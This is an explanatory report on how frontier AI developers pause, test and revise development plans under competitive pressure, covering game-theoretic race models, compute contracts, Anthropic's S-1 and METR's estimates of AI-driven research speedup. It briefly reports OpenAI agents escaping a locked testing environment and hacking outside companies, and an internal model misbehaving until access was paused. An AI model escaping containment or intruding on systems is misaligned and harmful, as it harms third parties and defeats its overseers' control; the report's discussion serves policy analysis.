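# Pausing, testing and revising AI development plans under competition

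## What does it mean to pause, test or revise an AI development plan?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The handful of companies that build such models plan when their computer chips will arrive, when training will start and roughly when customers will get the result. Pausing means stopping some named part of that work for a time. Testing means gathering evidence about what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. Revising means changing the plan based on that evidence. All three are harder when a rival is close behind, because the rival can use the time they take to catch up. Company heads, researchers and governments argued about pausing, testing and revising throughout 2026, often using the same word to mean quite different things.

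### The stages of development

Developers first secure computing capacity. They train a leading model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Whether they own or rent the chips, they commit to an amount of computing, a location and a start date well before anyone knows what the model will be like.

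Pretraining comes next. It is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a large body of data over weeks or months. The leading companies publish little about how they plan it, so the best record comes from developers just behind the frontier. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents how the team built six open models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Because pretraining takes most of the computing, the team made its main choices beforehand, from small experiments. For instance, it picked the mix of training data by predicting how a full-sized model would score. Most choices are set once pretraining begins, but the team trained its largest model in two phases and updated the data mix for the second. It also saved checkpoints,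 which are copies of the model at a given moment. A developer who pauses a run can resume from the last checkpoint instead of starting over.

In reinforcement learning, a later training stage, developers reward a model for doing tasks well. The schedule for this stage sets the tasks, the rewards and the number of days. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for work such as search and scientific reasoning, and merged them in a few minutes. It then tested the merged model, found gaps and ran a last round of training to close them. Everything after pretraining and its follow-up stage took 13.3 days. A fault that late training can correct therefore takes much less time to fix than one that comes from the pretraining data.

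Developers fit safety tests into whatever time the schedule leaves. In practice they alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, but the K2 Team lists its safety check last, after the work of making the model run efficiently. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for an earlier check, with structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI had good reason to want an earlier check, because a model can do damage long before its release. In July, the company's AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows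 for safety slowdown* recounts.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. The schedule sets which staff get access and when, and teams start to rely on the model from the day they get it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that exclusively internal use can be temporary or permanent, so a model may do a great deal of work without customers ever seeing it.

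Release is the stage with the most visible date. A company that serves a model from its own computers can still withdraw or change it after release. But once the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, it cannot take them back.

The finished model then helps to build the next one. Axios reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI said in September it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". If this goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, which then build better ones in turn. Developers already count on the current model's help when they schedule the next one, so delaying the current model delays both.

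### Pausing, testing and revising, stage by stage

What each word means depends on where in this sequence the company stands.

| Stage | Pausing | Testing | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying computing capacity | Hold back an order, or leave chips idle | Check forecasts of what more computing will yield | Order less, or give the chips to safety research |
| Pretraining | Delay the start, or halt at a checkpoint | Measure checkpoints while the run continues | Change the data, or go back to an earlier checkpoint |
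| Reinforcement learning | Suspend the run | Watch for cheating and other unwanted behaviour | Change the tasks or the rewards |
| Safety tests | Hold the model where it is until results arrive | Probe for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Add tests, or lengthen the window |
| Internal deployment | Withdraw staff access | Monitor real work for failures that earlier tests missed | Retrain, add safeguards, restore access to fewer people |
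| Release | Postpone the date, or suspend the service | Run a trial with selected partners | Offer fewer functions, or add safeguards |
| Building the next model | Keep the new model out of research for a time | Measure how far it speeds research up, and whether its work is sound | Limit the research tasks it may do |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from that year that involved pausing, testing and revising, in that order. The company gave some staff a model built to work alone for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added monitoring. It then checked the new safeguards against situations where the model had gone wrong before, and restored limited access.

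Physically stopping AI work is easy, but a pause disrupts everything a company had planned to do next. OpenAI can halt the output of its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

### Four things that people call a pause

When a company delays a model's release, customers can't use it yet, but staff may keep using it and training its successor. For example, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra in August 2026.

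Stopping a training run sets a developer back more, because the run can't produce a better model until it resumes. The researchers still have their computers, though, and can look for better methods on smaller models. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

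A halt to research would stop all work on making models more capable, including the smaller experiments. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for an international agreement (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

A permanent stop has no end date and no condition for resuming work. Few people who have thought about it expect one to last. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, reports that most participants assumed any pause would be temporary, because cheaper chips and better methods would eventually let almost anyone train a powerful model.

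Confusing a delay to one activity with a halt to all AI development makes people seem to disagree where they may not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay, he discloses that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A post on the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called this a pause. Both descriptions can be correct, because Amodei rejected a halt to all development and Anthropic delayed the start of only one activity. Similarly, Curi and colleagues report that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "We can't pause" because China would not. That is at least arguable as a claim about a national halt to AI development, but it was already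 false of training runs, since OpenAI had just paused some.

The 2023 debate suffered from the same trouble. An open letter had asked for a six-month pause, and one objection was that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a six-month ban on big runs would have stopped nothing. David Manheim, who took part in the debate, argued in *What's in a Pause?* that whether and how to stop depends on the details of the proposal, and that most of the discussion lacked them. Looking back, Manheim was most surprised by how misleading the terms had been, because many opponents were against something that supporters had not proposed.

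A pause can end on a set date or when somebody meets a condition. Anthropic has chosen a fixed waiting period for one purpose. It will keep each model that advances the frontier out of research on improving later models for 14 days after training, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, prefers a condition. She argues that "pacing", the companies' milder word for deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it, should mean "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. Outsiders can easily check a date, but 14 days may have little to do with what the tests find. A condition can be tied to the evidence, but somebody has to judge whether the company has met it, quite possibly the company itself.

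### What a test is worth

Testing, pausing and revising are of little use without one another. Without testing, a company learns nothing from a pause and can only guess at how to revise its plan. Testing without being ready to pause or revise is a less obvious mistake, and a small calculation shows what is wrong with it.

Suppose a company has a model with a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaw would cause 100 units of harm, measured in money or anything else, if the company went ahead with the model. A test catches 80% of flaws and gives a false alarm on 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the flaw, and the test would raise an alarm on 80 of them. It would also raise an alarm on 45 of the 900 sound models. That makes 125 alarms, of which 80 are real, so an alarm means a 64% chance of a flaw.

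With no test, the company goes ahead and expects to lose 10 units, which is 10% of 100. With the test, it stops whenever there is an alarm. It pays the cost of stopping, K, in 12.5% of cases. It still loses 100 units in the 2% of cases where the test misses a flaw, and that comes to 2 units on average. The value of the test is the difference:

10 − 2 − 0.125K = 8 − 0.125K

(This assumes that stopping gets rid of the flaw, and that K is at least 10. If stopping cost less than that, a company with no test would do better to stop every time.)

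The test is worth 5.5 units if the company loses 20 units by stopping after an alarm (K = 20). At K = 64 the test is worth nothing, because going ahead after an alarm also loses the company 64 units on average. If K is above 64, by these numbers the company does better to ignore the alarm and go ahead, as it would have done without the test.

K is the cost of the least costly revision that deals with the flaw. It is the cost of two weeks if two weeks of retraining is enough, but of months if the company has to pretrain again. A company that has kept its checkpoints and left slack in its schedule has a lower K than one that has not, so it gains more from the same test.

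Competition raises K. A company with no rivals that stops for six weeks loses money on idle chips and late sales. A company with a rival just behind it loses that money and may also lose customers, staff and its lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If K is 20 for a company alone in its field and 70 for the same company in a race, an alarm stops the work in the first case but not in the second, even though the model, the flaw and the test are the same.

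The second case is lock-in, where changing a plan has become so costly that new information no longer leads the company to change it. With this test, lock-in begins once K exceeds 64. A locked-in company may still run every test on its list and publish the results, so lock-in is hard to detect from outside.

Lock-in also depends on how good the evidence is. If the developers improve the test until it catches every flaw, but false alarms stay at 5%, an alarm means a 69% chance of a flaw, and the company at K = 70 still goes ahead. If they instead cut false alarms to 1% and leave the catch rate at 80%, an alarm means a 90% chance of a flaw, and the same company stops. When stopping would mean a large loss, the most important quality in a test is therefore that its alarms are reliable. But once K passes 100, stopping is a greater loss than the flaw itself, and even a perfect test would not change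 the company's decision.

The main American developers competing are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by Meta and xAI. Their chief Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Chinese companies have released many of their models for anyone to download, and Axios describes those models as closing the gap.

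## Why does a race make each developer less willing to stop?

A company that stops work on a risky model while its rivals carry on gives up some of its chance of being first. It also doesn't get the full benefit of its own caution, because a rival may cause the accident that the company stopped to avoid. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how far this pushes companies into risks that none of them wants. The answer depends a good deal on how dangerous the companies think their work is and how much the winner gains.

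### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later work usually starts from. Several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI, and the winner takes all. Each team has a capability, c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. With probability s the AI works, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody.

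A losing team gets a payoff of 1 − e if the winner's AI works, where e is "enmity", the team's loss from a rival's success. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Pausing to test or repair an AI system counts as extra safety in this model, since it lowers the risk and takes time.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let D be the leader's advantage. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It would then win, and would get roughly s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). So overtaking pays when

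s − D > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader therefore stays in front only if its safety is at most D/e. Reducing safety further would add risk without any benefit, so it chooses D/e (or full safety, if D/e is 1 or more).

Suppose D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, and both teams start with full safety. The follower would get 0.5 by letting the leader win, but nearly 0.8 by cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning, so it cuts. The leader then cuts its own safety to get back in front, and the two keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety is 0.4. At that point the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth no more to it than losing (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). The leader wins, with a 60% risk of disaster.

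Both teams end up worse off than if they had stayed at full safety. The leader expects 0.4 instead of 1, and the follower expects 0.2 instead of 0.5. Neither team was reckless or mistaken at any step. The follower did the most to drive safety down, even though it never won. People in a laboratory seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a study in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and being behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice.

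Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens with more teams and less information. They give each of n teams a capability picked at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, teams differ a lot in capability, so cutting corners gains a team relatively little. The formulas in the table are theirs, and the percentages are the risks of disaster those formulas give when μ = 1.

| What each team knows | Safety level (at most 1) | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
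|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ/(en) | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everybody's capability | D/e for the winner | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise, and one that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Less enmity between the teams lowers the risk in every case.

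More teams usually increase the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk then falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors increase the risk. In their model, when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed and less into safety. Above a critical market size, firms race towards artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

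### Moving early because the other might

Companies also choose when to act, and a firm may act early only because it fears its rival will. Economists call this a preemption game. The preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies it to two firms deciding when to release an AI model. In this game, a model improves the longer its developer works on it, quickly at first and then more slowly, but the first firm to release takes more than half the market.

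In Qi's main example, the first firm to release takes 70% of the market. A company with no rival would release at time 2.40 (the units are arbitrary), when its model has reached 91% of the best possible quality. Two rivals can't both wait that long, because if one plans to release at 2.40, the other does better by releasing just before it and taking the 70%. Each firm can foresee this, so both plan to release earlier and earlier, until they reach 0.38. At that point the model is so poor, at 32% of the best possible quality, that 70% of the market for it is worth no more than 30% of the market for a good model released without hurry.

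According to the standard theory of investment, a firm should wait when it knows little about how a project will turn out, and few projects are as uncertain as AI development. Yet the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment, even though both acknowledge that it could end in a global catastrophe. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses a preemption game to explain why.

Qi finds that a minimum quality standard fixes this because it directly bars early release, but that a compulsory waiting period can do harm. The harm occurs only if the developer has to freeze its model during the wait, competition is intense, and the first-mover advantage goes to whoever first announces a finished model. Firms would then supposedly announce earlier by the length of the wait, and customers would get a worse model on the same date as before.

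The preprint's algebra doesn't support this conclusion. A compulsory wait delays income for both the first firm and the second, so the delay cancels out when a firm compares the two positions. Firms would announce at 0.38, exactly when they would otherwise have released, and customers would get the same model later. This is much less worrying than a rule that makes models worse, but it adds little safety because a frozen model doesn't improve during the wait. Qi agrees that the delay makes the model better if developers may keep working on it. A waiting period should therefore leave developers free to fix problems found in testing.

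Voluntary promises to wait can hold in this game, but only if rivals can see a breach and punish it. Otherwise each firm ignores the other's promise and the first release comes at 0.38, as before. If the promises are credible, both firms can wait until as late as 2.40. Waiting is easier when the first firm's advantage is small and when both firms care more about future profits.

### Would each stop if the other did?

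Whether a promise to stop must be enforced by punishment depends on what a company would do if it knew its rival had stopped. Two standard games differ on this point. The numbers below are what one company gets in each case, and only their order matters for telling the games apart.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop (a) | 3 | 4 |
| It stops, the rival carries on (b) | 0 | 0 |
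| It carries on, the rival stops (c) | 4 | 3 |
| Both carry on (d) | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does. Both therefore carry on and get a payoff of 1 each, when both stopping would have given them 3 each. In the assurance game, or stag hunt, a company prefers to stop if its rival stops and to carry on otherwise. Two companies that would both like to stop may still race because neither is sure the other will stop.

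Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used a table of this kind to work out when AI companies would keep up an acceptable level of safety work. They were not writing about pauses in particular, but the same reasoning applies. If p is the probability that the rival will stop, a company does better to stop when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

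With the assurance numbers, p has to be above one half. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, no p is high enough, so trust alone isn't enough to make a developer stop. Under the formula, it would also help to have a better result when both stop, a smaller loss from stopping alone, a smaller gain from carrying on alone, or a worse result when everybody carries on. For example, if a company in the assurance game kept enough slack to raise b from 0 to 0.5, it would stop at any p above one third. As Askell and colleagues point out, any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the assurance game, but the reverse isn't true.

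Repetition can make the harder game more like the easier one. A company that takes advantage of a rival's pause this year can expect the rival to retaliate next year, which makes taking advantage less attractive. But if AI progress becomes very fast, the rival may have no later chance to retaliate, and companies would then act as if they were playing only once.

People often defend continuing to develop AI by saying "if we don't build it, then they will". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, challenges this reasoning and lets readers enter their own estimates of the probability of doom. That probability matters a great deal in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two competing firms. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and every step forward at the frontier risks a disaster that would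 permanently end both firms' profits. Once its rival has stopped, a firm compares the percentage by which the next step would raise its profits with the probability that the step would cause the disaster. If a month's work would permanently raise profits by 2%, the firm continues at a 1% risk and stops at a 3% risk.

A company that thinks the risk is low is in something like a prisoner's dilemma, while one that thinks the risk is high is in an assurance game. If a company puts the risk at 3% and its rival puts it at 1%, the company can't bring about a joint stop through good faith alone, because the rival would carry on even after seeing it stop.

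Companies' statements are weak evidence of whether they would stop if their competitors did. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis replied "I think so", and Amodei agreed. A player in an assurance game would say this sincerely, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to say it, because it gains when others stop.

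A company's response to learning that a rival has stopped would be much more informative. If it stops too, it is probably in an assurance game, and if it uses the time to get ahead, it probably isn't. Secret breaches of an agreement would also be informative, because a company in an assurance game has no reason to cheat a rival it trusts to have stopped (though checking that a rival has stopped is also hard). A company's private estimates of the risk in its next model and the money it expects to make from it would help too.

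Companies can also slow down and speed up again, which *Racing to Ruin* leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily at speed g, where 1 is the firms' own top speed. The firms are in danger whenever the more advanced of them is ahead of safety. Let α be how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, and λ the rate at which disasters strike when the firms are ahead of safety. If λ is constant, there are three ranges:

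- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, and racing is stable.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable and racing isn't.
- In between, either is stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Its width is (1 − g)β, so the range widens as a rival's progress does more harm to a firm. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes a safe pace easier to sustain.

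In the middle range, both firms would be better off at a safe pace, but a firm that slows down alone loses ground. In one example from this range, risk grows as the firms get further ahead of safety. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

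Here, information about rivals makes a safe pace easier to sustain, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. If firms can hide new models until they deploy them, a firm that breaks the truce can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, a long enough delay makes a safe pace impossible to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't reward a rival for restraint or punish it for racing. AI companies continually watch and respond to each other, so the newer result is probably the better guide.

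### Is it really a race?

Most of these models assume that coming first is worth a lot, but current market shares don't look like those of a winner-takes-all market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports figures from OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to models from many companies. The largest provider had 19% of usage there, and no other reached 16%. This is only one platform, and it presumably attracts people who like to switch between models. But Askell and colleagues also accept that the advantage of being first may be weak or absent in AI. A latecomer can benefit from the leader's research and knows more about what customers want. If the advantage is weak, companies have less reason to hurry.

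However, a contest can cause a race without being winner-takes-all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff" period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. One company wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves its odds. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has only a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

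Even so, the contest makes each company very unwilling to wait. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A rule that binds all three companies would justify a month's delay if it cut this total by 0.0025. A company racing on its own account accepts the month only if it cuts the total by about 0.083, which is 33 times as much. Only 0.0025 of that is the ordinary cost of earning money later. Another 0.005 comes in because each company counts just a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the contest. Changing how decisive the contest is gives these results:

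| Setting | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest twice as decisive | 14.6 | 81% |
| Main case | 18 | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 29.4 | 49% |
| Arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 55 | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three companies | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model can't show that the real contest is this strong. It does show that the objection matters. If being first is worth less than companies suppose, they have much less reason to race, and somebody who could convince them of it would do a lot of good. The model also suggests that if only one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals will slow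 only part of the way, and the risk will fall by much less than if the rule bound all three.

Present market shares may also not reflect the prize that companies have in mind. The first company to build a vastly more capable AI might be able to use it to overpower everyone else. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the worry alone could make otherwise responsible developers cut corners.

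Another objection is that there may be no single race, because there is no finish line. Armstrong's teams compete to build one AI that settles everything, whereas companies may go on overtaking each other indefinitely. Askell and colleagues reply that a company would still hurry to stay ahead, especially if the gap was small. That is true, but the two cases still differ. A company that loses its lead in an endless race can win it back, and it will meet the same rivals again, so stopping does it less harm and cooperation is more likely.

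Followers often catch up easily. This makes the lead smaller, so a pause is more likely to lose it, but a lead that won't last is also worth less, so the leader loses less if it's overtaken. In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety level is D/e, where D is its lead and e is the value of being first. If easier catching up halves both, from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.25, the leader still chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is still 60%. Easier catching up makes the race safer only if it reduces the value of being first by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

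Gan considers the extreme case, in which every company immediately publishes its capability findings. No company can then get ahead, so none gains by rushing, and all slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real companies publish late and withhold much of what they find, so a company can still gain some head start by rushing. Rivals abroad can also read what is published.

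## What makes a schedule hard to change once it is set?

A close rival makes it hard for a company to stop, but so do decisions the company makes long before any test result arrives. It signs contracts for computing power, sells shares, builds its research around its current model and promises customers the next one. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, because it had to disclose its finances in an S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public.

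### Computing contracts and debt

Anthropic gets most of its computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it signs the contracts well before it knows how much it will need. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the company had committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing by the first version of its S-1 in October 2026, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. It owes much of that even if nobody uses its AI. An amendment filed a week later put the total at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The commitment to Google alone grew by $6.8 billion between the two filings.

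OpenAI's plans are on a similar scale. In November 2025 its head, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported three months later that OpenAI was telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the second isn't necessarily a cut.

Anthropic has committed to payments over about two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of its annual revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Its customers have committed to far less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of that year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic tells investors that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

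Some of the money spent on AI chips is borrowed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The entity has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by the chipmaker Broadcom. The debt holders need Anthropic's lease payments to arrive on time, regardless of what a safety test finds.

A company owes the same computing bill whether it trains or pauses, so the bill is a reason to keep training only if the company might run out of money before work resumes. Anthropic wouldn't run out in a short pause. It spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, or about $370 million a week, so six weeks with every research chip idle would waste about $2.2 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion, so the loss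 would be under 2% of that, or about 5% if spending has tripled since. A halt of a year or two could put the company at risk of running out, especially if revenue stopped growing.

The chips needn't stand idle either, since a company can use them to serve customers. Anthropic was short of computing power in 2026. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long ones. This spending was the largest cause of its $567 million operating loss. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says that without the capacity, Anthropic has nothing to sell. So a company that pauses one training run could probably earn back part of the cost.

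In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, a quarter of what it spent on research. If it had halted all research and moved that capacity to customers, they would have had to use about five times as much computing to fill it. Anthropic would have had to cut its prices substantially, and after some months it would have been selling an older model than its rivals.

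Some contracts are easier to leave than others. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so leaving would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion. By contrast, Anthropic has leased a data centre in Kentucky for 20 years, and the owner won't finish handing it over until 2028.

### Investors and the stock market

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold about $81 billion of shares and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A private company can explain a pause privately to a few large investors, but a listed company reports its results every quarter, and its share price can drop within minutes of bad news. A lower share price makes raising money more expensive and reduces the pay of staff who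 hold shares.

Anthropic also sold those shares on the basis of a plan to use AI to improve AI. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. He also reads the company as saying that it will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside it) on its own, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Managers who later choose to slow down alone will have to explain to shareholders why they are departing from the plan they sold.

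The law allows Anthropic's directors to hold back a profitable model because it's unsafe. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' money against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the law protects such a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and made a choice that a sensible person could have approved. But the same law protects directors who weigh these interests and choose speed, and members of the public can't sue them for it.

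Outside shareholders can't easily vote for a faster schedule either. An independent trust elects most of the board, and a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But as Mowshowitz points out, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so its power to insist on a pause is weaker than it looks.

Investors' main remaining way to apply pressure is the price at which they provide more money. Anthropic doesn't need much more money soon. In the terms it filed two days before listing, the company itself was selling 97% of the shares on offer, so most of the proceeds add to its cash. In the same month as the offering, Amodei disclosed the delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next pretraining run, so going public evidently doesn't rule out a delay of that length.

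### Dependence on the current model

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code and that, according to the S-1, the company's models do more and more of its research. If the company withdraws a misbehaving model from its staff, all its other work slows down, including safety research. The work needed to fix the model may therefore slow down as well.

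METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has tried to measure how much AI is speeding Anthropic up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, holding some 15 interviews and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

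The team's main measure was a score that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 without the newest unreleased models.

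After weighing this with other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

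These numbers give a rough estimate of how much a company's research would slow down without AI. If research runs at twice its old pace and AI provides 80% of the gain, then without AI it would run at 1.2 times the old pace, which is 40% slower than now. The table repeats this calculation for the other two figures that METR thought possible. It shows how many weeks of progress, at the current pace, the company would lose by going without AI for six weeks.

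| Current pace, compared with before | Speed lost without AI | Progress lost in six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18% | 1.1 weeks |
| 2 times | 40% | 2.4 weeks |
| 3 times | 53% | 3.2 weeks |

The true loss is probably larger, because AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, and people who have stopped writing code themselves won't immediately return to full speed. Still, work would slow rather than stop. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

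Staff who use the models would guess that taking one away causes a much bigger loss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the idea may turn out to be bad. But managers who believe the 12-times figure will be far more reluctant to take a model away than the measured speed-up would justify.

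A company can also withdraw only its newest model and return to the previous one. The forum post *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export* considers this option for Mythos, a model that Anthropic's staff informally credited with speeding up research about fourfold. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, estimated the speedup at 1.55 times. The post suggests the loss might be modest because Anthropic could fall back on an older model, Opus 4.8.

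Outsiders can't easily tell how strong this dependence is. In the public version of a report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR used the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on its expectations for future models.

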